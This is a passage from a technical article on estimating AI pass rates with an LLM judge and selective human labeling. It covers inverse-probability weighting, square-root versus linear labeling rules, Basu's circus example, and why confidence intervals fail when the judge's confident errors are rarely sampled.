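The 3 points are probably an overestimate, because many of those errors come from bad labels. In the 240 answers that Li and colleagues audited, the human check reduced JEV's error count from 30 to 10. A cutoff might also beat random labeling on other data. On RewardBench, JEV made only 24 errors at a confidence of 0.9 or above in 1,500 pairs, which could shift an average by at most 1.6 points. But an evaluator can't tell from the labels below the cutoff how large the error above it is.

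Li and colleagues also escalate to GPT-6 Astra rather than to people. GPT-6 matched the benchmarks' labels on 75% of the 1,106 items JEV was unsure about. Its net error on those items would add to the bias.

### What cutoff systems offer instead

These systems mostly aim to get individual verdicts right at low cost, which an evaluator can test on labeled data. Li and colleagues use about 100 labeled items to look for the cheapest cutoff that loses no more than two points of accuracy compared with sending everything to GPT-6. In repeated trials, cutoffs chosen using only the measured loss lost more than two points on the remaining items 40–50% of the time. Requiring the upper confidence bound on the loss to stay within two points cut this to about 5%.

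*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a guarantee about how often accepted verdicts agree with people. The user picks a target, such as 90% agreement. The procedure starts from a very strict confidence cutoff and lowers it step by step. At each step it uses human-labeled examples to calculate an upper bound on the disagreement rate, and it stops before the bound exceeds 10%.

They tested this on comparisons of summaries, with 500 labeled examples and three judges of increasing cost. The system accepted about 56% of the verdicts and met the 90% target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they instead treated GPT-4's confidence as perfectly calibrated and accepted every verdict whose stated or computed confidence was at least 0.9, they met the target in only 42% of the splits.

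In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) give the judge a second try before it abstains. If the judge's confidence in its verdict on a factual answer is low, the system searches the web and has the judge try again with the results. For a fixed pair of cutoffs, one for each try, they prove an upper bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts, and the bound holds with high probability. *SCOPE* (2026) also controls this error rate, for judges that compare two responses.

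Such a guarantee limits the bias of an average but doesn't remove it. If a system accepts 56% of the verdicts, at most 10% of those are wrong, and people label everything else, the estimated pass rate can be off by up to 5.6 points in either direction. In their experiments, Badshah and colleagues leave out the items on which the judge abstains. This is fine for measuring the accuracy of accepted verdicts, but it would change what a pass rate measures, because the average would cover only the answers on which the judge was confident.

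With a cutoff, all the conditions for an unbiased estimate can hold again if people also label a small random sample of the accepted verdicts. For example, if they label everything below the cutoff and a random 2% of the items above it, the labeling probabilities are 1 and 0.02, and each error found above the cutoff counts as 50 errors. Chew and Williams similarly require a minimum labeling probability for every group of items when a fixed rule sets the priorities.

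### Basu's elephants

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over all possible draws, but an evaluator makes only one draw. The proof from the worked example contributes either 1 or −199, never its correct value of 0. With thousands of items, such errors may largely cancel within a run, but unbiasedness doesn't guarantee this.

The statistician Debabrata Basu made this point in *The Circus Example* (1971), where a circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. Records from three years earlier show that an elephant called Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this estimate can't be unbiased, so they agree to choose the elephant at random, with probability 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4900 for each of the other 49.

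The draw picks Sambo, as expected. The statistician then insists on dividing Sambo's weight by its probability of selection, so the estimate for the whole herd is only 100/99 of Sambo's weight. The statistician loses the job after telling the owner that, if the draw had picked the big elephant, Jumbo, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes if Sambo is drawn and 19,600 tonnes if any other elephant is. The average estimate is 0.99 × 4.04 + 0.01 × 19,600 = 200 tonnes, which is the herd's true weight, although no single draw gives an estimate close to it.

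Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, call this a "weak paradox" and compare the statistician's formula with one that divides by the sum of the weights, which is more stable but slightly biased. When only one elephant is sampled, its inverse-probability weight cancels in the second formula, which then gives the owner's original estimate of 50 times the elephant's weight.

The estimate used with AI judges is less fragile than the statistician's because it applies the inverse-probability weights only to the judge's errors. The circus could have done the same with its old records. Suppose the records list every elephant at 3.9 tonnes, or 195 for the herd, and each is 0.1 tonnes too low. Weighing Sambo gives an estimate of 195.1, close to the true total. Weighing any other elephant gives 195 + 0.1 × 4,900 = 685. Good records usually make the estimate sensible, but it is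 still far too high in one draw out of a hundred.

Confident errors correspond to the other 49 elephants. In the running example, each of the judge's 200 errors on long proofs has a 0.5% chance of getting a label. If all 200 are wrong proofs that the judge passed, the estimate should drop by 2 points to correct for them, and each one that people find lowers it by 2 points. Leaving the other answers aside, people find exactly one of the errors in about 37% of runs, and the estimate is right. In 26% they find two or more, and the estimate is at least 2 points too low. In the remaining 37% they find none, so the estimate is 2 points too high, and people's labels agree with the judge's verdict on every proof they labeled.

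## When the variance exceeds that of uniform labeling

The circus statistician's estimate went wrong because the selection probabilities were unrelated to the elephants' weights. The same formula gives an estimate with no variance if each item's probability is proportional to its value (*Smoothing, sampling, Basu's elephants*). The statistician could have come close to this by setting the probabilities in proportion to the old recorded weights.

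The weights multiply an AI judge's errors, so the labeling probabilities need to be higher where those errors are larger. The variance of the estimate shows how closely the judge's stated uncertainty has to track the size of the errors.

### The variance formula

The long proof that the judge wrongly passes has a labeling probability of 0.5% and contributes either 1 or −199 to the estimate. The variance of this contribution is (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1), because the draw ξ has variance π(1 − π) and weighting it by 1/π divides that variance by π². The variance is 199 for this proof, but would be 19 at a labeling probability of 5%, as under uniform labeling, and 4 at 20%. An answer that the judge graded correctly adds no variance at any labeling probability, since Y − f is 0.

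Zrnic and Candès give the variance of the whole estimate:

variance = (1/n) × ( Var(Y) + E[ (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1) ] )

Here n is the number of items, 10,000 in the running example, and E is now an average over items. Var(Y) is the variance of the human labels, which is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 at a pass rate of 70%. This variance appears because the 10,000 questions are a sample of those the developer could have asked, and it would remain even if people labeled every answer.

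Separating out the "− 1" leaves a single piece that depends on π:

variance = (1/n) × ( Var(Y) − E[ (Y − f)² ] + E[ (Y − f)² / π ] )

The last average is the sampling term. Under uniform labeling at 5%, it equals the judge's error rate divided by 0.05, so a judge that is wrong on 10% of answers has a sampling term of 2.0. For a given set of verdicts, the variance differs between labeling rules only through this term. If a rule doubles the term relative to uniform labeling, each of its labels is worth half as much as a uniform one.

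### The best rule uses a square root

Before people label an answer, the evaluator can at best know how large the judge's errors tend to be on similar answers. We write e² for the expected value of the squared error (Y − f)², given what the evaluator knows about the answer, and e for its square root. When verdicts are either right or wrong, (Y − f)² is 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right, so e² is the judge's error rate on such answers.

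The budget fixes the average labeling probability, which is 0.05 here; call it b. Raising one item's π slightly lowers its part of the sampling term, e²/π, at a rate of e²/π². If that rate is higher for one item than for another, moving some labeling probability toward it reduces the variance. Under the best rule no such move helps, so e²/π² must be the same for every item. This gives

π = b × e / E[e]

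An answer with four times the error rate should therefore be only twice as likely to go to a person. Zrnic and Candès call this an oracle rule, because nobody knows e in advance. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) identifies the rule with Neyman allocation, a method from the 1930s for dividing a survey sample among groups.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the same square root for combining a cheap rater with an expensive one, and adjusts it because no probability can exceed 1. The adjusted rule sends every item above some level of expected error to the expensive rater and applies the square root to the rest.

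### Why the linear rule only ties when the judge is calibrated

The simplest form of confidence-based labeling makes π proportional to the stated uncertainty itself, with no square root. Putting π = b × u / E[u] into the sampling term gives

sampling term = E[u] × E[e²/u] / b

Under uniform labeling, the sampling term is E[e²] / b, and e² is the product of u and e²/u. The average of a product minus the product of the averages is a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. So

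uniform sampling term − linear sampling term = Cov(u, e²/u) / b

The linear rule beats uniform labeling only if Cov(u, e²/u) is above zero. With right-or-wrong verdicts, e²/u is the actual error rate divided by the stated one, and this ratio must tend to be higher where the judge is less sure. Confident errors lower the covariance because they raise the ratio where u is small.

If a judge understates every error rate by the same factor, the ratio is constant, the covariance is zero, and the linear rule has the same variance as uniform labeling. This holds for any factor, including 1, so the rule brings no improvement even when the judge is perfectly calibrated and reports its exact error rate on every answer. The rule varies the labeling probability too much with confidence. An answer with 40 times the error rate of another gets 40 times the labeling probability, when about six times would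 be best. Compared with uniform labeling, the rule adds exactly as much noise on confident answers as it removes on doubtful ones.

When a judge is too confident by a fixed number of points, the linear rule gives a higher variance than uniform labeling. The earlier judge was 10 points too confident, so its actual error rate is twice the stated one at a confidence of 0.90 and 11 times the stated one at 0.99. If half the answers fall at each level, 500 labels under the linear rule give an estimate only as precise as about 217 labels under uniform labeling.

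Zrnic and Candès mixed the linear rule with some uniform labeling, so the savings they reported on the Pew survey are consistent with this.

The linear rule is also right when the uncertainty score predicts the size of the judge's error. For example, if the judge grades essays from 0 to 100 and u predicts how many points the grade will be off by, u can be used in place of e, and π should be proportional to u. Zrnic and Candès do this for numerical predictions, training a second model to predict the size of the first one's error. But a right-or-wrong verdict is off by either 0 or 1, so the average size of its error is the error rate, which is e². If a model is trained to predict the size of such errors, π should still be proportional to the square root of its prediction.

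The literature does not always distinguish uncertainty scores that measure the root mean squared error from those that give the probability of a wrong verdict. Ma and Candès write that the proportional rule minimizes the variance when the target is a single average, which is true for the first kind of score but not the second. They also note that a linear rule can be a poor choice when very small or very large uncertainties need separate treatment, and their method learns from data how the labeling probability should depend on uncertainty.

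Some evaluators use the judge's probability of a pass in the estimate instead of its verdict, so f is 0.6 rather than 1 for a doubtful pass. This makes the linear rule worse relative to uniform labeling. If the judge is perfectly calibrated, the expected squared error is u × (1 − u), and dividing by u leaves 1 − u, which falls as u rises. The covariance is then negative, so the linear rule has higher variance than uniform labeling even though every probability is correct.

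### 10,000 answers and 500 labels

Suppose the judge reports 99% confidence on 9,000 of the 10,000 answers and is wrong on 5% of those (450 errors). It reports 60% confidence on the other 1,000 and is wrong on 40% of those (400 errors). The judge is calibrated on the answers where it reports 60% confidence and overconfident by 4 points on the rest.

The average stated uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049. Under the linear rule, a confident answer has a labeling probability of 0.05 × 0.01 / 0.049 = 0.0102, and a doubtful one has 0.05 × 0.40 / 0.049 = 0.408. The sampling term is

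0.9 × 0.05 / 0.0102 + 0.1 × 0.40 / 0.408 = 4.41 + 0.10 = 4.51

Under uniform labeling, it is the overall error rate of 8.5% divided by 0.05, or 1.70. The 500 labels therefore give the same precision as about 189 labels chosen uniformly.

Almost all of the 4.51 comes from the confident answers. People label about 92 of them and can expect to find four or five of the 450 errors, each with a weight of 98. They use the other 408 labels on the 1,000 doubtful answers, where more labels barely reduce the variance.

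The table compares four labeling rules on these answers, assuming a true pass rate of 70%.

| Labeling rule | π at 99% confidence | π at 60% confidence | Sampling term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 5% | 1.70 | 1.35 points |
| Proportional to 1 − C | 1.0% | 40.8% | 4.51 | 2.15 points |
| Proportional to the square root of 1 − C | 3.3% | 20.6% | 1.57 | 1.30 points |
| Best rule, using the true error rates | 4.2% | 12.0% | 1.40 | 1.23 points |

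Averaging 500 random human labels and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of 2.05 points. The linear rule does slightly worse than that here, although using the same verdicts with uniform labeling would cut the error by a third.

With the same wrong confidences, the square-root rule still has lower variance than uniform labeling, so 500 labels give about the same precision as 540 would under uniform labeling. The overconfidence does less damage because the rule turns a 40-fold difference in stated uncertainty into a roughly sixfold difference in labeling probability. If the judge were as accurate as it claimed, with errors on only 1% of the confident answers, the sampling term would be 0.98 under both the linear rule and uniform labeling. It would be 0.47 under the square-root rule, equivalent to more than doubling the number of labels.

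The square-root rule offers only limited protection, though. If the judge is wrong on 10% of the confident answers instead of 5%, the sampling term is 2.95 for the square-root rule, 8.92 for the linear rule, and 2.60 for uniform labeling. With these stated confidences, the linear rule does worse than uniform labeling once the error rate on confident answers passes the stated 1%, and the square-root rule does worse once it passes about 6.3%.

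### Why the usual measures miss the problem

The judge in the example would look respectable in a validation study. Its accuracy is 91.5%, its expected calibration error is 3.6 points, and the AUROC of its confidence is 0.70. Its average stated uncertainty is about five times as high on wrong verdicts (0.19) as on right ones (0.036).

These averages hide the problem because the sampling term depends on 1/u, which is largest for the errors the judge was surest about. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the covariance test simplifies: the linear rule beats uniform labeling only if the harmonic mean of the stated uncertainty u over the wrong verdicts (1 divided by the average of 1/u) is higher than the ordinary average of u over all answers.

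In the example, the harmonic mean is 0.0185 and the overall average is 0.049. Their ratio also gives the value of the labels: 500 × 0.0185 / 0.049 ≈ 189.

An evaluator could estimate both numbers from an earlier batch of human labels, ideally a uniform sample. But a few extreme errors can dominate the harmonic mean, and a small batch may miss them, which would make the linear rule look better than it is. A good result on 20 or 30 errors is therefore weak evidence for the rule, but a bad result is a strong reason to avoid it.

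For the same reason, we can't tell from the average confidences that Yu and colleagues reported for small models whether the linear rule would have beaten uniform labeling. That depends on how many of the wrong choices the models made with almost no stated uncertainty.

### The gain has a ceiling and the loss does not

Lowering the wrongly passed proof's labeling probability, π, can increase its variance far more than raising π can reduce it. Raising π from 5% to 20% lowers the variance from 19 to 4, and the largest possible reduction is 19. Lowering π from 5% to 0.5% increases the variance by 180.

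Over a whole set of answers, the best rule has a sampling term of (E[e])² / b, compared with E[e²] / b for uniform labeling. No rule can therefore improve on uniform labeling by more than a factor of E[e²] / (E[e])². This ratio is 1 if the judge is equally unreliable on every item, and it grows as the errors become more concentrated. In the example it is 1.21, so even an evaluator who knew the exact error rates at both confidence levels could only make 500 labels as precise as about 608 uniform ones, a gain of 108 labels, whereas the linear rule lost 311.

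The gain has a further limit when verdicts are either right or wrong. If no kind of answer has an error rate above 50%, the ratio is at most 1 / (2 × overall error rate). The 50% cap is assumed because an evaluator who knew of a kind that exceeded it could reverse the judge's verdicts on those answers. For a judge that is wrong on 10% of answers, the gain is at most a factor of five. Reaching that limit requires all the errors to fall within one fifth of the answers, where the judge is wrong half the time.

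A more accurate judge raises the maximum gain from selective labeling but makes coming close to it less likely, because the judge's errors would have to fall within an even smaller share of the answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues found this tension in simulations with pass-or-fail ratings. When the judge is accurate, its error rate can't vary much between items, so choosing selectively which ones to label helps little. The same is true when the judge is about equally inaccurate on all items.

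The linear rule can make the sampling term larger than under uniform labeling, by a factor of up to the average stated uncertainty divided by the smallest. This factor grows without limit as the smallest u approaches zero. The next table uses the same judge and errors as the example and changes only the confidence the judge reports on the 9,000 answers.

| Confidence on the 9,000 answers | Their labeling probability | What 500 labels are worth under uniform labeling | Standard error |
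|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (calibrated) | 2.9% | 500 | 1.35 points |
| 99% | 1.0% | 189 | 2.15 points |
| 99.9% | 0.12% | 23 | 6.1 points |
| 99.99% | 0.012% | 2 | 19 points |

The judge's verdicts are identical in all four rows, so its accuracy is too. But as its reported confidence gets closer to 1, the estimate goes from useful to worthless. Token probabilities are especially prone to this problem because they often exceed 0.999 after the judge has written out its reasoning.

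A single confident error can raise the variance above that of uniform labeling. In the earlier best case for confidence-based labeling, all the errors fell among 2,000 doubtful answers. The sampling term was 0.4, compared with 2.0 for uniform labeling, and the standard error was 0.7 points. Now suppose the judge reported a confidence of 0.9999 on the other 8,000 answers and got one of them wrong. That answer has a weight of about 20,000 and adds 2.0 to the sampling term. The standard error rises to 1.6 points, higher than under uniform labeling.

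Owen (2018) gives the same warning in *Monte Carlo* about importance sampling, a simulation method that uses the same kind of weights. It can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but it can also produce infinite variance.

### Results on real data

Tests on real data have mostly found small differences between confidence-based and uniform labeling. Martinon and colleagues found a slight gain using Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence, which is close to the tie that the formula gives for a calibrated judge. The confidence scale may also have helped, because a judge limited to whole numbers from 0 to 10 can't report an uncertainty like 0.001.

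Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, questioned whether labeling by uncertainty helps at all. They reran Zrnic and Candès's code on the Pew survey and compared uniform labeling with a rule that was half uniform and half based on uncertainty. Uniform labeling gave slightly narrower intervals. On two more real datasets and a synthetic one, its intervals were about as narrow as the mixed rule's, and often narrower.

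The form of the rule may explain part of this. In Sfyraki and Wang's survey experiment, the uncertainty score is linear in the probability of the less likely answer, and the model's probability serves as f. In this setup, the linear rule has higher variance than uniform labeling even with perfect calibration. But the form of the rule can't be the whole explanation, because they had similar results on politeness scores and wine ratings, where they trained a model to predict the size of the error. A linear rule has the right form for that prediction, so either the errors were about equally large everywhere, or their size was hard to predict.

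Sfyraki and Wang also prove that a rule should settle on a constant labeling probability if it learns from past items but ignores the current one. This isn't evidence against using a judge's confidence, because confidence is information about the current item.

When the uncertainty scores are poor, the linear rule can have clearly higher variance than uniform labeling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* shows this on the Pew survey with a model trained on little data.

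Even with the square root, the gain over uniform labeling can be small. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in chatbot comparisons. A small model, Gemma-3 4B, was the cheap rater, and the majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash runs served as the expensive one. The square-root rule reached a typical error of 5 percentage points on about 40% of the budget needed with the expensive rater alone. Most of that saving came from using the cheap ratings at all, and uniform labeling, which also uses them, saved nearly as much. The same was true for question-answering data with human labels.

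The advantage grew when they kept only the comparisons in the top and bottom quarters of Gemma's uncertainty, which made the items differ more in difficulty. An ideal version of the rule, which used the cheap rater's actual error on every item, often did much better still. They take this as a reason to work on better uncertainty estimates. But better estimates can't achieve all of that improvement, because even a perfectly calibrated judge's confidence gives only how often similar verdicts are wrong, not which ones.

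The clearest failure of stated confidence comes from an artificial task. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra written descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and asked it to predict how 100 rolls of each would fall. The descriptions ranged from no information to a strong description of the bias. Lail measured the error as the total distance between the prediction and the die's true probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column below divides the square of the average error by the stated uncertainty to approximate e²/u.

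| Information about the die | Average error | Stated confidence | Squared error / stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 91% | 3.1 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| Directional | 0.34 | 59% | 0.3 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 15% | below 0.001 |

The ratio is ten times higher for the dice with no information, where the judge was surest, than anywhere else. This pattern makes the covariance negative. If the four kinds of description were equally common, the linear rule would need about three times as many labels as uniform labeling. Across individual dice, higher confidence went with larger errors (a rank correlation of 0.22). Lail also found that checking the least confident predictions did no better than checking random ones. Predicting dice is very different from grading answers, and the experiment used one model and one prompt design, so the size of the effect may be different for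 a judge that grades answers.

Lail's second experiment is closer to ordinary labeling. The same model predicted how 100 people had labeled each of 3,113 sentence pairs for whether one sentence followed from the other. Its prediction error was about three times what random variation between annotators would produce. Its stated confidence averaged above 90% and didn't track the errors.

Lail recommends that experts label the items on which the judge lacks knowledge, rather than those on which the experts disagree. This advice suits predicting how people would label each item, because more labels can't remove a real disagreement, but it doesn't suit estimating an average from one human label per item. If people split 60 to 40 on an answer, any verdict will differ from at least 40% of the labels they could give. Those differences add to (Y − f)² just as the judge's mistakes do, so a labeling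 rule for estimating a pass rate has to account for them too.

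## Confidence intervals when confident errors are rarely drawn

The variance formula uses the judge's error on every answer, but an evaluator sees only the errors that people find, so the confidence interval has to come from the same labels as the estimate. If people happen to label none of the judge's confident errors, the interval leaves out the noise that those errors cause, and it can be narrowest in the runs where the estimate is wrong.

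### How the usual interval works

Call f + (Y − f) × ξ / π an answer's corrected value. The estimate is the average of these values, so Zrnic and Candès use the standard interval for an average:

estimate ± z × (standard deviation of the corrected values) / √n

Here z is 1.645 for a 90% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval. An interval's coverage is the share of runs in which it contains the true value, so a 90% interval should have 90% coverage.

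This works if the average is close to normally distributed and the observed standard deviation is close to the true one. Both hold in the limit as the number of items, n, grows while the labeling rule stays fixed. Zrnic and Candès also assume the Lindeberg condition for the version of their method that updates the rule as labels come in. Under this condition, no single corrected value may contribute a disproportionate share of the variance. More precisely, the share of the variance that comes from values further from the mean than any fixed multiple of √n must shrink to zero as n grows.

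With 10,000 answers, √n is 100. A labeled error has a corrected value of −19 or 20 under uniform labeling at 5%, which is small compared with √n, but a confident error can have a corrected value several times larger than √n under confidence-based labeling.

### A judge that is 99.9% confident

Suppose the judge reports 99.9% confidence on 9,000 of the 10,000 answers and wrongly passes 90 of them. It reports 60% confidence on the other 1,000, wrongly passing 200 and wrongly failing 200. The true pass rate is 70%, and the judge's is 70.9%. The 1% error rate on confident answers is plausible, since about 2% of the verdicts to which JEV gave a probability of 1 disagreed with the benchmark's label.

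The average stated uncertainty is 0.0409. With 500 labels and π proportional to 1 − C, the labeling probabilities are

confident answers: 0.05 × 0.001 / 0.0409 = 0.00122

doubtful answers: 0.05 × 0.40 / 0.0409 = 0.489

People label about 489 of the doubtful answers and 11 of the 9,000 confident ones. Each of the 90 confident errors has a 0.00122 chance of being labeled, so the expected number labeled is 90 × 0.00122 = 0.11, and the chance that none are labeled is about 90%. If people label a confident error, it gets a weight of 818 and lowers the estimate by 8.2 points.

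| | No confident error labeled | One confident error labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 90% | 10% |
| Typical estimate | 70.9% | 62.7% |
| Standard error computed from the labels | 0.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Typical 90% interval | 70.1% to 71.7% | 49% to 76% |

The true standard error, from the variance formula, is 2.8 points. About 97% of the variance comes from corrected values of −817, which are eight times √n in magnitude, and nine runs out of ten contain no such value. The standard error estimated from a single run is not close to 2.8 points, whether or not the run contains one.

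When people label no confident errors, the estimate is 0.9 points too high on average, and the interval extends only 0.8 points to each side. It contains the true value only if the remaining noise happens to pull the estimate down, which occurs in about 44% of these runs. When people do label a confident error, the interval is so wide that it almost always contains the true value. The overall coverage is

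0.896 × 0.435 + 0.104 × 1 ≈ 0.49

A nominal 90% interval therefore contains the true pass rate about half the time. Nearly all of its misses are too high.

This calculation assumes that the 10,000 questions are a random sample of the questions the developer cares about and that the remaining noise is normally distributed. If the developer wants the pass rate on only these 10,000 questions, the interval can leave out the noise from sampling questions. It then shrinks to about 0.3 points on each side and contains the true pass rate only about 11% of the time.

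The result also depends on most of the errors being of one kind, as JEV's were on HaluEval. If half of the 90 errors were wrong fails, the two kinds would cancel out, and coverage would be near 90%.

Coverage also changes with the number of confident errors. It would be about 78% with 45 wrong passes and 22% with 200. It improves again only once the errors are common enough for people to find several of them. The next table gives the coverage of a 90% interval when the confident errors all have the same weight and direction and cause all the noise.

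| Expected number of confident errors labeled | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 91% |

The judge from the earlier example, with 99% confidence and 450 errors on its confident answers, falls near the lower end of the acceptable range. People could expect to label 4.6 of those errors, and if all the errors were wrong passes, the interval's coverage would be about 86%. The estimate is noisy, but its interval mostly reflects that noise. For the judge with 99.9% confidence, people would need to label about 45,000 of 900,000 answers to expect ten confident errors. The theory behind the interval is correct, but it would apply only with a labeling budget of that size.

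With the same judge and budget, uniform labeling would give a 90% interval of about 1.8 points on each side, with coverage close to 90%. Confidence-based labeling would give an interval less than half as wide in nine runs out of ten, so an evaluator who tried both and kept the narrower interval would usually pick the worse one.

### Why published experiments found good coverage

Zrnic and Candès repeated the labeling draw 1,000 times on the Pew survey and found that their intervals met the 90% coverage target. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* is a closer comparison because some of its tests set labeling probabilities proportional to 1 − C, using GPT-4o's stated confidence. The tasks were to estimate the share of right-leaning news articles, the effect of hedging on politeness and the share of headlines containing misinformation. Small labeling probabilities often made the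 intervals wide, but coverage was still near 90%. The paper's theory holds only in the limit of large samples, so its evidence that the intervals work with realistic numbers of labels comes from these experiments.

The weights in these experiments were probably much less extreme than 818. Zrnic and Candès mixed some uniform labeling into their rule. In their protein experiment the mixture was half uniform, so no weight could be more than twice the uniform one, which would limit the weights to 40 in the running example. They used almost no uniform labeling on census data, but the error-prediction model there rarely gave very small values. The GPT-4o tests of the plain rule had no such protection, but models asked for a number between 0 and 1 tend to give round ones. If the judge in the example had reported 0.95 instead of 0.999, the largest weight would have been 34.

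GPT-4o's errors were also easier to find. Its labels agreed only moderately with people's on several of these tasks, so it probably made many errors even at high confidence. If a judge is wrong on 20% of its confident answers, people who label 11 of them will find about two errors, and the interval will be wide. The wide intervals in *Robust Sampling* fit this explanation. Coverage is more at risk when a judge is rarely wrong and almost certain, as a strong current model may be on most items.

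The way Zrnic and Candès measured coverage may also have helped a little. They kept the items fixed and repeated only the labeling draws, but their interval also allowed for noise from sampling the items.

### Research on limited overlap

Economists and medical statisticians call this problem limited overlap. They estimate the effect of a treatment by comparing people who received it with people who didn't, often weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of being in the group they ended up in. Overlap is limited when some kinds of people almost never receive the treatment, or almost always do. The estimate used with AI judges has the same form, with "labeled" in place of "treated".

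An evaluator sets the labeling probabilities and so knows them exactly, whereas researchers usually have to estimate the chance of treatment. But even with known probabilities, standard confidence intervals can "fail silently" when the effective sample is small, as Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) find in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*.

*Robust Confidence Intervals for Average Treatment Effects under Limited Overlap* (Rothe, 2015) explains that the error in coverage comes from the thinnest part of the data. When people fall into a limited number of groups, the interval's accuracy depends on the number of observations in that part, and a large total sample doesn't make up for having few there. By this reasoning, the interval in the example is about as reliable as one based on 11 labels, although the evaluator paid for 500.

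Rothe replaces 1.96 with a larger value from Student's t distribution, which statisticians use for small samples. The intervals typically become 10–30% longer, but they can be up to six and a half times as long when the smallest group has only two observations. The correction makes little difference once every group has more than about 50 observations.

This remedy wouldn't help in the runs where people find no confident errors. Rothe's formulas weight each group by its observed variance, and 11 labels that all agree with the judge have a variance of zero. The group that needs the correction therefore has no effect on it. Fifty labels wouldn't be a safe minimum either, because at an error rate of 1%, 50 labels have a 60% chance of containing no errors. Rothe derived the method for outcomes with a smooth, symmetric distribution, and the distribution of rare errors is very different.

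Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, show that the estimate may not become normally distributed even in very large samples, depending on how common probabilities near zero are. The usual normal approximation holds in the limit if, roughly, small probabilities are rarer than they would be under a uniform distribution. If they are more common, the variance is infinite and the estimate follows a heavy-tailed, often lopsided distribution.

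The result requires that outcomes keep varying as the probability of drawing an answer for labeling approaches zero. With an AI judge, the weighted outcome is the judge's error, so the result applies if the error rate stays above some minimum however confident the judge becomes. A judge that reports confidence near 1 on most answers and still makes a few errors there might not meet this condition.

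Ma and Wang also note that the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates noise by repeatedly resampling the collected data, fails in the heavy-tailed case. They instead use subsampling, which draws smaller samples, and correct for bias. But no resampling method can produce a confident error that isn't in the data, so neither the bootstrap nor subsampling would help in nine out of ten runs here.

Hong, Leung and Li (2018) are more optimistic in *Inference on Finite Population Treatment Effects Under Limited Overlap*. They study a fixed number of groups in which the chance of treatment shrinks as the sample grows, and prove that the usual standard errors remain valid in the limit. Standard methods can do poorly in smaller samples but quite well in larger ones, even when the probabilities are small. This is consistent with the example, whose interval would become reliable at tens of thousands of labels.

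Researchers often drop or cap the largest weights, which narrows the interval but can also move its center away from the true value. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, intervals from uncapped weights were wide and fluctuated around the true effect. When they chose the cap that gave the shortest interval, the estimate drifted away from the true effect as overlap got worse.

Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, proves that capping can still give valid intervals if the cap loosens at the right rate as the sample grows and the predictions are accurate enough where the cap applies. In simulations with severely limited overlap, 95% intervals covered the true value 93.5% of the time with 10,000 observations and 95.3% with 100,000. For an AI judge, a cap would apply to its most confident verdicts, so the second condition assumes that those verdicts are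 accurate, which is what the labels were supposed to test.

### Checks before trusting an interval

An evaluator can first check how far one label could move the estimate. This can be done before buying any labels, because the weights depend only on the judge's confidence. The maximum is the largest weight divided by the number of answers. In the example this is 818 / 10,000, or 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 under uniform labeling. If the maximum is larger than the margin of error the evaluator hopes to report, the labeling rule needs to change.

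The evaluator can also calculate how many labels to expect at each level of confidence. An interval based on 500 labels may be unreliable if only 11 of them fall on 90% of the answers. After labeling, the number of confident errors found matters more than the number of labels. The coverage table suggests that an interval is reasonably safe with about ten such errors and doubtful with one or two.

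Finding no errors is the hardest case to interpret, because it could mean that the judge is excellent or that the sample is too small. The "rule of three" gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate in this case. If the true error rate is p, the chance that m random labels contain no errors is (1 − p)^m, or approximately e^(−mp). This falls to 5% when mp is about 3, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/m. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credited the rule to Hanley and recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

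For 11 labels, the exact limit is 24%. If the judge wrongly passed 24% of the 9,000 confident answers, these errors would raise the pass rate by 21 points. Eleven labels are too few to rule this out, although the usual interval extends only 0.8 points below the estimate.

Zrnic and Candès describe intervals that remain valid with any number of labels, as long as there is a known minimum labeling probability. These intervals have to allow for errors that people haven't seen. If a run draws no confident errors, a valid 90% interval for this example would have to reach more than 15 points below the estimate. An interval that wide is of little use, so it is better to label more of the confident answers.

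By the rule of three, people would need to label about 270 of the 9,000 confident answers, and find no errors, to limit the possible effect of confident errors to 1 point of the pass rate. Uniform labeling would put about 450 of the 500 labels on the confident answers. The 270 labels must be a random sample of the answers they represent. If the judge's confidence ranges from 0.99 to 0.9999, most labels will fall near 0.99 and provide little evidence about the answers near 0.9999, so the evaluator should apply the rule separately to narrow ranges of confidence.

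## Mixing the labeling rule with uniform labeling

An evaluator can get more labels on the judge's most confident answers by making part of the labeling rule uniform. Zrnic and Candès average two labeling probabilities for each item:

mixed π = (1 − τ) × π + τ × n_b / n

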